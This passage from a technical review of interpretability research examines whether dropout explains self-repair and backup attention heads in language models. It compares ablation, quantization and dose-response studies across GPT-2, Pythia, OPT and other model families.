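McGrath and colleagues found compensation in the last of these models, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Rushing and Nanda also found it both in GPT-2, which was trained with dropout, and in Pythia and Llama, which were not. Dropout could still increase the amount of compensation, or change how much of it is true backup. Comparing GPT-2 with the other models can't show whether it does either, because they also differ in size, training text and architecture. A clean test would need two models that differ only in dropout.

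### Matched training runs

Liu and colleagues trained such models for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, mainly to test whether dropout still improves performance. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, on 10 billion tokens of web text, and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, on a large mixed collection of text. They compared runs without dropout to runs with dropout in the attention and MLP blocks, at a rate of 0.1 for BERT and 0.3 for Pythia. They also tried "early dropout", which they switched off after the first 35% of training.

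The models trained without dropout did better on every measure of performance. They predicted held-out text more accurately. The Pythia models were also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, on a test of 67 grammatical phenomena. After further training, BERT was better at answering questions about a passage and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training was also worse than using none. *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to dropout in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In those models, dropout still helped when data was scarce and overfitting was a risk, and it may have helped somewhat even when data was plentiful.

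In the part of the 2025 study most relevant to redundancy, Liu and colleagues tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT. Each fact was a triple, such as a country, the relation "capital of" and a city. They shuffled the final items among facts of the same type, edited the model to produce the new pairings, and checked its answers on both the edited facts and unrelated ones. They reasoned that a fact stored in one place should be easier to change than one stored in several.

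They used two editing methods. MEND, which converts the gradient for a desired change into an edit of the model's weights, worked significantly better on the model trained without dropout. The difference held across five training seeds but was tiny, with both models succeeding roughly 99.2% to 99.7% of the time. ReFT, which edits the model's internal representations instead of its weights, succeeded about 92% to 94% of the time and showed no significant difference between the models.

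Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which makes the model harder to edit. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because they did no ablations and did not count copies. They avoided methods that locate facts by disrupting activations, because the results of those methods depend too much on the input. The model trained with dropout was also worse overall, which might by itself make it slightly harder to edit. Even if it does hold extra copies, they could all be active at once, which would be parallel redundancy and wouldn't show whether heads step in for one another.

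A second matched comparison, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), examines the weights of two versions of Pythia 160M that are identical except for dropout on the residual stream. The researchers expected dropout to make the model store information redundantly across the entries of the stream. They looked for signs of this in the singular values of the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. These values measure how strongly the matrix responds along each of its main directions. If some entries duplicate others, certain directions should have almost no effect on the logits, so their singular values should be close to zero.

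The singular values were generally lower in the model trained with dropout, with the widest gap among the ten or so smallest. Dropout therefore had the predicted kind of effect, but this suggests redundancy between entries, which residual dropout removes, rather than between heads. A low singular value also shows only that a direction hardly affects the logits, which could have causes other than duplication. The comparison does not include ablations of matched heads in the two versions, so it does not measure compensation.

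*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes a related effect in toy networks, where dropout cut the number of features by up to half, perhaps because each feature used more of the network's capacity.

No published study seems to have measured compensation in two language models that differ only in dropout, although such models already exist. Liu and colleagues have released some, and EleutherAI's version of Pythia 160M trained with attention dropout is especially suitable, because that form of dropout is the most likely to produce backup heads. Researchers could run the name-mover knockout on that version and on the standard one.

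## Compensation measured in models trained without dropout

The evidence begins with a few comments on the AI Alignment Forum about how GPT-Neo does the "Mary and John" task. Arora, in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*, suggested that GPT-Neo might be strange because its developers trained it without dropout, and said he would expect dropout to be the reason backup heads exist. Neel Nanda shared this intuition but replied that Arthur Conmy, a co-author of *Interpretability in the Wild*, had mentioned seeing some backup heads in GPT-Neo too, which Nanda called "wild". Conmy then described a small test of his own.

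The test involved induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and the model has just read "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and raises the logit for "B". Conmy gave GPT-Neo ten random tokens followed by the same ten tokens again, so the model could predict the second half only by copying. Four heads in layer 6 had the induction attention pattern. Ablating head 6.1 (layer 6, head 1) increased the loss, while ablating the other three, heads 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11, decreased it. Once 6.1 was ablated, however, also ablating those three increased the loss, so they helped the model when 6.1 was missing.

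Conmy's impression was that compensation still occurs without dropout, "just to a lesser extent". Nanda may have had this exchange in mind, since his phrase "to a lesser degree" is so similar.

The test shows very little. All four heads are in the same layer, so removing 6.1 cannot have changed the outputs of the other three. Later layers must have used those outputs differently, as Conmy also guessed. The heads do interact, but the other three did not take over from 6.1 as in serial backup. Conmy also reported no comparable result for GPT-2, so his comment doesn't show whether the effect is smaller or larger than in that model.

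GPT-Neo is also a poor representative of models trained without dropout. Nanda found that its token embeddings share a large constant offset: their average length is 11.4, and the length of their mean is 11. The model also seems unusually fragile. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026; not the lead author of *Interpretability in the Wild*) deleted two randomly chosen directions from the residual stream of several models. This destroyed at most 3% of the ability to copy repeated sequences in GPT-2 and Pythia, but 60% to 98% in GPT-Neo, which Wang left out of the comparison. If random damage has such a large effect, a surprising result from removing four heads is hard to interpret.

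### Removing whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model

McGrath and colleagues made the first systematic measurements. Their model had the design and training set-up of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, but only 7 billion parameters. It had 32 layers and was trained without dropout or any method that skips layers. They gave it 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and studied the token it ranked as the most likely continuation.

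For each statement, they calculated the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on that token's logit. They then ablated each layer in turn by substituting its outputs on 15 other statements. Single substitutions gave noisy results, but on average they reduced the ablated layer's direct effect to about zero.

For most statements and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, a sign of compensation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the logit. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed, and several later MLP layers lowered the logit less than before.

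McGrath and colleagues described these examples as largely anecdotal, so they measured the response for every layer and every statement. They added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers and compared this sum with the direct effect they had removed. The relationship was strongest when they ablated attention layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance between statements.

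The 92% figure measures how predictable the response is, not its size. If later layers always restored a tenth of what was missing, a straight line would account for 100% of the variance, although 90% of the loss would remain. The slope of the line measures the size of the response, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13, so the response did not make up the whole loss. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

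Early and late layers showed no such pattern. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect, but early layers write almost nothing directly to the logits, so there was little direct effect to restore. Late layers do write directly to the logits, but few layers come after them to compensate.

This is strong evidence that compensation doesn't require dropout, because the effect appeared across more than a thousand statements and the researchers knew how the model had been trained. It is weaker evidence of backup. When the researchers ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that pushed the logit down less, which *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would count as opposition already present in the intact model. Later attention layers, whose responses look more like backup, played a larger role when the researchers ablated earlier layers.

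Ablating a whole attention layer also removes all its heads at once, including any that do the same job in parallel. The measured response can therefore come only from other layers, and doesn't show how the model would respond to losing a single head. McGrath and colleagues did not run the experiment on a model trained with dropout, so we can't tell from their 70% figure whether compensation is weaker without dropout.

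### Removing single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing whole layers was too drastic and that smaller ablations might give cleaner results. They also wanted to know whether compensation occurs on ordinary text, because the earlier work had used narrow sets of sentences. They ablated one attention head at a time while running the model on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. They tested Llama 7B, several sizes of Pythia, and GPT-2 small and medium, generally using a million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models.

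Researchers plotted each head's average direct effect in the one-billion-parameter Pythia against the average change in the correct token's logit after the head was removed. For many heads, removal lowered the logit by noticeably less than the head had directly added to it. The other models, including Llama and the other Pythia models, showed the same pattern.

A head usually has a large direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so an average over all text mostly reflects tokens where its effect is small. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured compensation on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. They found compensation for heads in the later layers of all the models, but the amount varied widely, even within a layer. Some of these heads were in the last layer of a Pythia model, where only the final rescaling can compensate, so no spare component is involved.

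Rushing and Nanda reported no single percentage for compensation. They wrote that their plots rule out any simple law, such as the model always restoring 70% of a late head's contribution. A percentage would also be unstable, because calculating it means dividing by the direct effect, which is often close to zero. A few tokens with tiny direct effects can therefore dominate an average. For example, if a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the logit happens to rise by 0.05 when the head is removed, the compensation is 0.06, or 600% of the direct effect.

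The results were just as noisy within a single head. Rushing and Nanda picked four heads in Pythia-410M and plotted 5,000 tokens for each. Two of the heads showed compensation on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens almost nothing made up for the missing head, while on others the correct token's logit rose, so removing the head improved the prediction. For the other two heads, the size of the head's contribution was not clearly related to how much removing it hurt the prediction. One of these, head 14 in layer 20, had a large direct effect on some tokens, and they suggest that later components may compensate for it almost fully.

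Ablating single heads therefore did not give cleaner results than ablating a whole layer, and it did not show the regularity that McGrath and colleagues found at layer 23. This may be because a layer combines many heads, so their individual irregularities average out. The two studies also used different text, and predicting ordinary text requires a wider range of abilities than predicting factual statements.

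A reliable, dedicated backup for a head should restore a similar share of that head's contribution whenever the head is missing. Compensation that falls short on one token and overshoots on the next looks more like a side effect of components with other functions. This variation doesn't rule out real backups on particular kinds of text, though. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small might also look erratic if someone averaged their behaviour over a million tokens of web pages and code.

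### Do induction heads have backups?

Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that two kinds of head are exceptions and don't seem to be repaired. These are induction heads and previous-token heads, the latter of which pass information about each token to the position after it. They guess that both kinds always do their basic jobs in normal operation, so the model doesn't need replacements for them. This seems to conflict with Conmy's anecdote about induction heads in GPT-Neo.

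Gong and colleagues have since tested copying in eight models other than GPT-2, including three Pythia models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, they found the four strongest induction heads on sequences of repeated random tokens. They then used their search method to pick the ten other heads whose ablation effect grew most once those four were removed. They removed all fourteen and measured how much less probable the correct repeated token became. For comparison, they removed the same four heads along with ten random ones.

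Ablating the selected heads did more damage than ablating random ones in all eight models. The damage was 1.9 times as large in Pythia-160M, 6.6 times in Pythia-410M, 5.0 times in Pythia-1.4B, 4.6 times in GPT-Neo-1.3B and 2.9 times in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying in these models therefore relies on more than a few heads.

This doesn't show that the additional heads were dormant beforehand. Gong and colleagues also tried choosing the ten heads by how much damage each did when removed from the intact model, which cannot identify dormant backups. In GPT-Neo-1.3B, heads chosen this way did 8.8 times as much damage as random ones, compared with 4.6 times for their own method. The simpler method also did better in Llama 3.1 8B and slightly better in Pythia-160M. In at least these three models, the result can be explained as well by heads that were already working as by hidden backups. Backup heads have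 been documented only in GPT-2 Small, so the researchers could not check their search against known backups in any model trained without dropout.

Wang reached a similar result with a different method, using the weights of GPT-2 Small alone to work out which heads are placed to pass information to each other and sorting the heads into groups. One group of 30 contained all five of the main induction heads. Replacing the outputs of those five with their averages destroyed 60.8% of the model's copying ability. Doing this to all 30 destroyed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads from the same layers. Replacing any one of the other 25 had little effect, and Wang concludes that they carry redundant machinery. However, some of them may do a different job, such as supplying information that every induction head needs. Removing those would stop copying even if the model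 had no spare induction heads.

These findings may be compatible with what Rushing and Nanda observed. Suppose a model has several induction heads that work in parallel, and none changes its output when another fails. Copying would then survive the loss of a few heads, as it did in the experiments, but compensation would be zero, because it requires a later component to change its output. Conmy's four heads could not have responded to each other, since they share a layer.

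A result from GPT-2 Small also suggests that induction heads are harder to replace than name movers. When Gong and colleagues removed the induction heads from the "Mary and John" circuit, the margin for the correct name fell by 1.34 logits, compared with 0.28 when they removed the three main name movers. The induction heads act early in this circuit and affect the answer through other heads, so the larger drop could also reflect how much depends on them.

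### Compensation at different model sizes

The most detailed measurements in models trained without dropout come from Gupta and colleagues, who studied how compensation changes with model size in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these models on the same text in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain the results.

The task was again to complete sentences of the "Mary and John" type. In each model, the researchers looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the right name and raise its logit, and ranked them by direct effect. They then removed more and more of these heads and estimated what happened when the model had lost 0.5 logits of direct contribution. Removing the top ten heads from every model would have made the comparison unfair, because those ten contributed 1.3 logits in one model and 3.7 in another.

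At that point, Pythia-410M had restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, so its margin for the right name was 0.05 higher than before the damage. Pythia-12B had restored about 0.12, which left a drop of 0.38. In Pythia-410M, two heads offset about three quarters of the loss by suppressing the right name less.

They then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new sentences, with damage of roughly 0.8 logits. They had already chosen the heads and the ablation strength using other sentences. The table gives the results in logits, and a negative drop means that the margin rose. For the last two columns, they froze some of the later heads at their outputs from the intact model so that these heads could not respond to the damage.

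| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in margin | Share restored | Drop with backups frozen | Drop with backups and suppressors frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 | 1.02 |

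The three smaller models restored everything they had lost and a little more, while the three larger ones restored less than half. This looks more like a sudden drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline. There is only one trained model of each size, so the exact location of the drop may be an accident of these training runs. The error estimates cover variation between sentences, but not between training runs.

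The "backups" in the table are the heads whose responses had helped most on the earlier set of sentences. The 1B model had one such head and the 12B model had 34. Freezing them made the drop larger at every size. The larger models therefore still have heads whose responses reduce the drop, even though these models restore less overall than the smaller ones.

In the 2.8B model, freezing 19 heads increased the drop from 0.48 to 1.32 logits. The researchers had removed 0.89 logits, so the drop would have been about that size if nothing else had responded. Some other components must therefore have been increasing the drop, and the 19 heads had been offsetting that as well as the original damage. This fits the researchers' untested suggestion that opposing responses partly cancel.

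In the 1B model, attention heads other than the suppressors contributed an extra 1.11 logits in total after the ablation. But freezing the one head that accounted for most of this changed the drop by only 0.10. Freezing the suppressors too increased the drop by almost another logit. The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of response substitute for each other, so even the compensation is redundant in this model trained without dropout. In the ordinary damaged run, the responding head restored the signal and the suppressors kept suppressing it. When the researchers froze that head, the signal stayed weak and the suppressors suppressed it less.

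### Other kinds of damage and another model family

Gupta and colleagues also tried a less artificial kind of damage, quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. They reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately poor settings to make the damage large. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits. The margin fell by only 0.54 logits because the rest of the model made up about two thirds of the loss, which shows that compensation does not require silencing a head completely.

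With better settings and damage as close to 0.5 logits as possible in each model, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, though it did not rise smoothly across the sizes in between.

The pruning results were more mixed. The researchers switched off half of each model's attention heads, always sparing the suppressors. In one version, they searched up to 200,000 random selections for the three that removed the most top retrieval heads. After these "unlucky" selections, the models still restored part of the loss, and larger models restored less. After ordinary random selections, restoration was around zero and showed no clear trend with size. Pruning half the heads also removes many that might have compensated, and ordinary selections remove fewer retrieval heads, leaving less to restore. These results therefore provide little evidence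 about how a model copes with losing one component.

The researchers repeated some of the tests on Meta's OPT family of models. Copy suppressors again offset less of a 0.5-logit loss as the models grew, and at 6.7 billion parameters their response slightly added to the loss. Under quantization, the share that reached the output rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

Meta trained OPT with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which Gupta and colleagues do not discuss. The decline with size therefore appears in a family trained with dropout as well as in one trained without it. If dropout reliably gave models more spare capacity, we would expect the largest OPT model to hold up better than the largest Pythia model, but it restored almost nothing under quantization. Quantization is only one kind of damage, however, and the amounts of damage were not exactly equal. When the researchers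 ablated heads instead, OPT-6.7B did compensate substantially.

### Is there less compensation without dropout?

None of these studies set out to test Nanda's phrase "to a lesser degree", but some of their figures allow a rough comparison.

The closest comparison between models trained with and without dropout comes from the "Mary and John" task, because researchers have removed the heads that supply the name in both GPT-2 and Pythia. In GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI very probably trained with dropout, Gong and colleagues found that the three main name movers contributed 2.52 logits to the correct name's margin over the other name. Removing them lowered the margin by 0.28, so the model restored about 89% of their contribution. The three smaller Pythia models restored more than 100%, but after losing only about 0.8 logits. When Gupta and colleagues removed the top ten retrieval heads, which did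 more damage, Pythia-410M restored about 80% and Pythia-12B about 29%.

On these figures, GPT-2 Small is much like a small Pythia model. It has about 124 million parameters, fewer than any of the six Pythia models in the comparison, so given the trend with size, one would expect it to restore a large share even if it had been trained without dropout.

Freezing heads is another way to compare the models, and it is closer to the idea of backup. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues froze its eight documented backup heads, and the margin fell by a further 0.57 logits, or 23% of the contribution they had removed. Freezing the eight heads found by their own search instead lowered it by 0.90 logits, or 36%. In the Pythia models, the corresponding share ranged from 13% in the 1B model to 95% in the 2.8B model, and was 35% in the 12B model. The two teams chose the heads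 differently, so small differences are not meaningful, but there is no sign that heads in Pythia respond less helpfully than those in GPT-2 Small.

Wang's results on copying point the other way. Wang removed the five main induction heads from six models, which then lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their copying ability. The losses were smallest in the medium and large versions of GPT-2, both trained with dropout. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Pythia-2.8B is larger than either and lost more. This is the best support for Nanda's phrase in these studies. But GPT-2 Small, from the same family, lost 60.8%. If dropout made copying robust in the larger versions, it is unclear why it did so little in the small one. The test also doesn't distinguish parallel copies from backups.

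Gong and colleagues found that backup heads in GPT-2 Small contribute more as more name movers are removed, which makes dropout a more plausible cause there. Ablating a backup head lowered the margin by 0.05 logits on average with no name movers removed, and by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 with one, two and three removed. Dropout would mostly have trained the backups to replace a single name mover, but a response that grows with the damage could carry over to the removal of all three. This graded response is not unique to models trained with dropout, however. McGrath and colleagues found that the response in their model, which was trained without it, was also roughly proportional to what they had removed.

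These comparisons are all weak, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in size, training text and design. For example, an MLP in GPT-2 can respond to an ablated head in the same layer because it runs after attention, whereas Pythia runs the two in parallel. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 XL, which is about the size of Pythia-1.4B, and found substantial compensation, but they did not match the damage to that in the Pythia models. Liu and colleagues avoided such differences by training matched models, but did no ablations on them.

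Model size alone greatly changes the share restored, which ranged from 32% to 128% across six Pythia models trained on the same text, apparently without dropout. Comparing GPT-2 Small with Pythia-12B would suggest that dropout greatly increases compensation, while comparing it with Pythia-1B might suggest the opposite. Nanda may still be right that redundancy is weaker without dropout, but the measurements so far don't establish this, and they show no sign of it on the task where researchers first found backup heads.

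## How much of the compensation is true backup

Rescaling and suppression release can both produce compensation in a model that has no spare components. Nanda's guess is about why a model would learn backup circuits, so superposition isn't needed to explain whatever share of the compensation comes from these two effects.

### The final rescaling

A head in the last layer of a Pythia model is the easiest case to analyse, because only the final rescaling can compensate. Rushing and Nanda derived how much compensation this produces.

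Let r be the final residual stream, S the number by which the rescaling step divides it, and u the direction along which the model reads off the correct token's logit. S is proportional to the length of r. The logit is the dot product of r and u, divided by S. Ablating the head changes r by Δh and the divisor from S to S′, so the new logit is

(r·u + Δh·u) / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is Δh·u / S, because Rushing and Nanda calculate direct effects with the original divisor. The new logit is therefore S/S′ times the sum of the old logit and ΔDE. Subtracting the old logit gives

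Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Compensation is Δlogit − ΔDE, which simplifies to

compensation = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The last bracket is the logit that the other components supply. If the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, this logit automatically increases by 2%.

In the earlier example of a last-layer head, the head supplied 0.5 of a logit of 10, so the compensation was 0.02 × 9.5 = 0.19. A wrong token with a logit of 2, to which the head added nothing, gains only 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. Compensation measured on the margin between the two tokens is therefore 0.15, which is most of the 0.19.

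Now suppose the head had added only 0.1, but removing it shrank the divisor by the same amount. The logit would then rise by about 0.1. Rescaling alone can therefore produce the overcorrection that Rushing and Nanda saw on some tokens.

The divisor usually shrinks because a head that strongly boosts the right token often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing its output therefore shortens the stream. A replacement from an unrelated text seldom points that way, so it doesn't restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation.

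They also estimated the size of the effect across models. On each head's top 2% of tokens, they divided the compensation due to rescaling by the head's direct effect. They counted negative ratios as 0 and ratios above 100% as 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average, which was around 30% in many layers of most models.

Clipping affects the result a lot. For example, three tokens with ratios of −20%, 10% and 400% average 130% before clipping and 37% after it. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise measurement. The 30% is a share of the head's direct effect, although their paper sometimes describes it as a share of the compensation. If later components restored another 30% of the direct effect, rescaling would account for half of the compensation.

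This part of the compensation involves no redundancy. It can arise in any model with a final rescaling step, with or without dropout, and it disappears if the experimenter holds that step's divisor at its original value.

### Heads that suppress copying

Suppression release can also be a side effect, if the suppressing component has a useful function in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) identified such a function for head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two negative name movers in the "Mary and John" circuit.

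Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" in the text and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

They found the mechanism in the head's weights. For about 96% of the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend to that token more than to any other. For about 85%, attending to a token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text, 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained.

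This explains why the head compensates for lost name movers. In the intact model, the name movers predict "Mary", so the negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the negative heads work the same way, but their input contains less of a prediction to suppress, so they lower the logit less.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the compensation comes from this by ablating the name movers and recording how much each later component's contribution to the margin changed. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the two negative name movers, accounted for 39% of the net change. The other 61% is also a net figure, in which some components helped and others hurt, so it isn't all backup.

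Copy suppression heads lower the model's loss on ordinary text by correcting naive repetition. This can explain why training keeps them even if no earlier component ever fails, so the compensation they provide needs no separate explanation.

Copy suppression also occurs without dropout. The preprint *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) reports it in the Pythia models, though in a weaker form than in GPT-2. Dropout may not be the reason for the difference. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, while Pythia uses separate matrices. With a shared matrix, a token's embedding tends to raise that token's own logit, and one theory in the preprint is that negative heads correct for this. The published version adds that copy suppression is weaker in larger models, including Llama 2, which fits the decline in suppression release that Gupta and colleagues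 measured as Pythia models grew.

### Neurons that erase

McGrath and colleagues found that MLP layers produced much of the compensation in their model by erasing less. To find the neurons responsible, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer in Pythia-160M and, for each token, picked the neuron in that layer that compensated most. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the head was ablated, although the layer as a whole was usually raising that logit.

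A few neurons can have a large effect, but which ones respond depends on the text. Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama 7B and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10% of that effect. In the Pythia-160M test, however, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens. This looks more like many neurons that each suppress particular predictions than like a dedicated backup for the head.

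The method exaggerates the importance of individual neurons because it picks the largest of thousands of responses after the fact. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in these layers changed their contribution noticeably, and that many of these changes cancelled out. In Llama 7B, only the top-ranked neuron was typically an erasure neuron, so others that responded strongly may have been adding support. Erasure neurons therefore explain some of the MLP layers' response, but nobody has worked out how much.

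### Reducing the signal in steps

Some components might still switch on when an earlier one fails, though *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that compensation doesn't work this way. In its experiments, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted, and the researchers measured the margin of the right verdict over the wrong one.

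In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, account for more than half of the margin in favour of the right verdict. Giving these neurons their activations from the opposite statement reduced the margin by 53% to 57%. The average margin still favoured the right verdict, so information about the statement's truth must also reach the output by other routes.

The researchers then varied the core's signal in steps. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 3, doesn't favour either verdict. The dose, λ, locates any other value relative to that midpoint:

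λ = (value − midpoint) / (intact value − midpoint)

On the true statement, the normal activation of 5 is a dose of +1, the midpoint is a dose of 0, and the activation from the false statement is a dose of −1. Every ablation falls somewhere on this scale, but with the usual methods the experimenter doesn't choose where. Zero ablation, for instance, would give this neuron a dose of −1.5, which pushes the model toward "false" harder than the false statement does, rather than removing the signal.

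With the core held at a given dose, the researchers measured the contribution E of each later component. They gave the component the activation it has on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive E means that the component supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it works against it. For most components, E followed a straight line:

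E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, so that contribution must come from other routes. The slope γ is the strength of the component's fixed link to the core. The paper calls components with a negative slope counterweights and those with a positive slope relays.

If a component switched on after damage, its contribution would stay level and then jump, not follow a straight line. The researchers fitted their lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½, where the median error was 9% of each component's range. Adding a curved term hardly changed the slopes.

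This is good evidence against a switch with the same threshold on every statement. It is weaker evidence about individual statements, because the researchers tested the lines against averages over roughly 500 pairs. The average could change smoothly even if each statement had its own threshold.

Of the 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Slopes tended to be larger when the component's input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. We would expect this if the link is built into the model's weights. The models showed the same response before instruction tuning, so it comes from pretraining.

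The researchers repeated the test on the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup reported in this circuit is the release of a link that was already active.

A negative slope alone doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a proportional backup, though, and the paper's neurons seem to include both. The table gives the contributions of four of them in logits, calculated from the published slopes and intercepts:

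| Neuron | Core intact (λ = 1) | Core signal removed (λ = 0) | Core signal reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13033, layer 27 of Qwen2.5 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| 8773, layer 31 of Mistral | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| 4907, layer 24 of Mistral | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5072, layer 24 of Mistral | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Neuron 5072 is a relay, and the other three are counterweights. Neurons 13033 and 8773 push against the right verdict in the intact model and push less as the core's signal weakens, so their compensation is suppression release. Neuron 4907 contributes almost nothing while the core works but supports the right verdict when the core's signal is gone. It is therefore a backup, although its response is gradual and its link to the core is permanent.

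Neuron 4907 is a small backup. Reversing the core's signal in Mistral removes about 3.3 logits per statement, and this neuron then provides only 0.19 logits of support. In all four models, the counterweight with the steepest slope was a suppressor. The study therefore suggests that release is the larger effect among the components tested, but it doesn't rule out backup.

Some counterweights in the study changed from opposing the right verdict to supporting it as the dose became negative. This isn't a sign of backup either, because a component that always opposes the core will support the right verdict when the core's signal is reversed. A component's contribution at λ = 0 is more informative, since any support there has to come from the component's own access to the answer.

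#### Why rescaling mattered less here

The researchers also calculated that, for the leading counterweights in three of the models, rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in the neuron's contribution. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the two percentages measure different things.

Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output, which tends to shorten the residual stream. The dose experiment replaced one activation with another, which sometimes lengthened the stream. Rescaling also acted on a different quantity. In a deletion experiment, a 2% increase applies to the whole remaining logit, so a logit of 10 gains 0.2. In the dose experiment, it applies to a single neuron's contribution, so a contribution of −1 becomes −1.02 and opposes slightly more. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* recommends a separate control for rescaling in deletion experiments.

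#### Limits of the dose experiment

The dose experiment in the four modern models covers one task and measures the verdict at a single token. The researchers chose components by scanning the weights for those whose output most strongly promotes or suppresses words about truth and falsity, such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They fixed the list before running any doses, so they couldn't favour components that happened to respond. But the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays describes this list and may not hold for the model as a whole, because components whose output is harder to read could behave differently.

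The study also doesn't report what share of all compensation its counterweights provide. In the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, the main responding components restored only about 6% to 11% of the margin that the intervention destroyed, compared with 11% to 27% in the versions before instruction tuning.

### Layers that correct the layer before

Components of modern models seem to oppose each other routinely, even in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. They measured the cosine similarity between these additions, averaged over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

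If each layer only built on the last, the similarity would be zero or positive. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. This is large for vectors of this size, since two random vectors with as many entries as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream would almost never have a similarity below −0.1. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, and layers further apart did not show it.

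The models learn this behaviour during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds several candidate features and the next layer, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

They did test whether the next layer really responds to the one before. They scaled a layer's contribution up or down before passing it on, and the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion, much as in the dose experiment. They also examined how the next layer reacts to small changes along the strongest directions in the earlier layer's output. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the reactions clustered around two values, complete reversal and reinforcement by about half. The next layer therefore removes some of what it receives and strengthens some of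 the rest.

Given these findings, suppression release should occur even without redundancy. But Patrawala and colleagues measured directions in the residual stream and didn't trace the effect to the logits, so it isn't clear how much of the compensation in other studies comes from suppression release.

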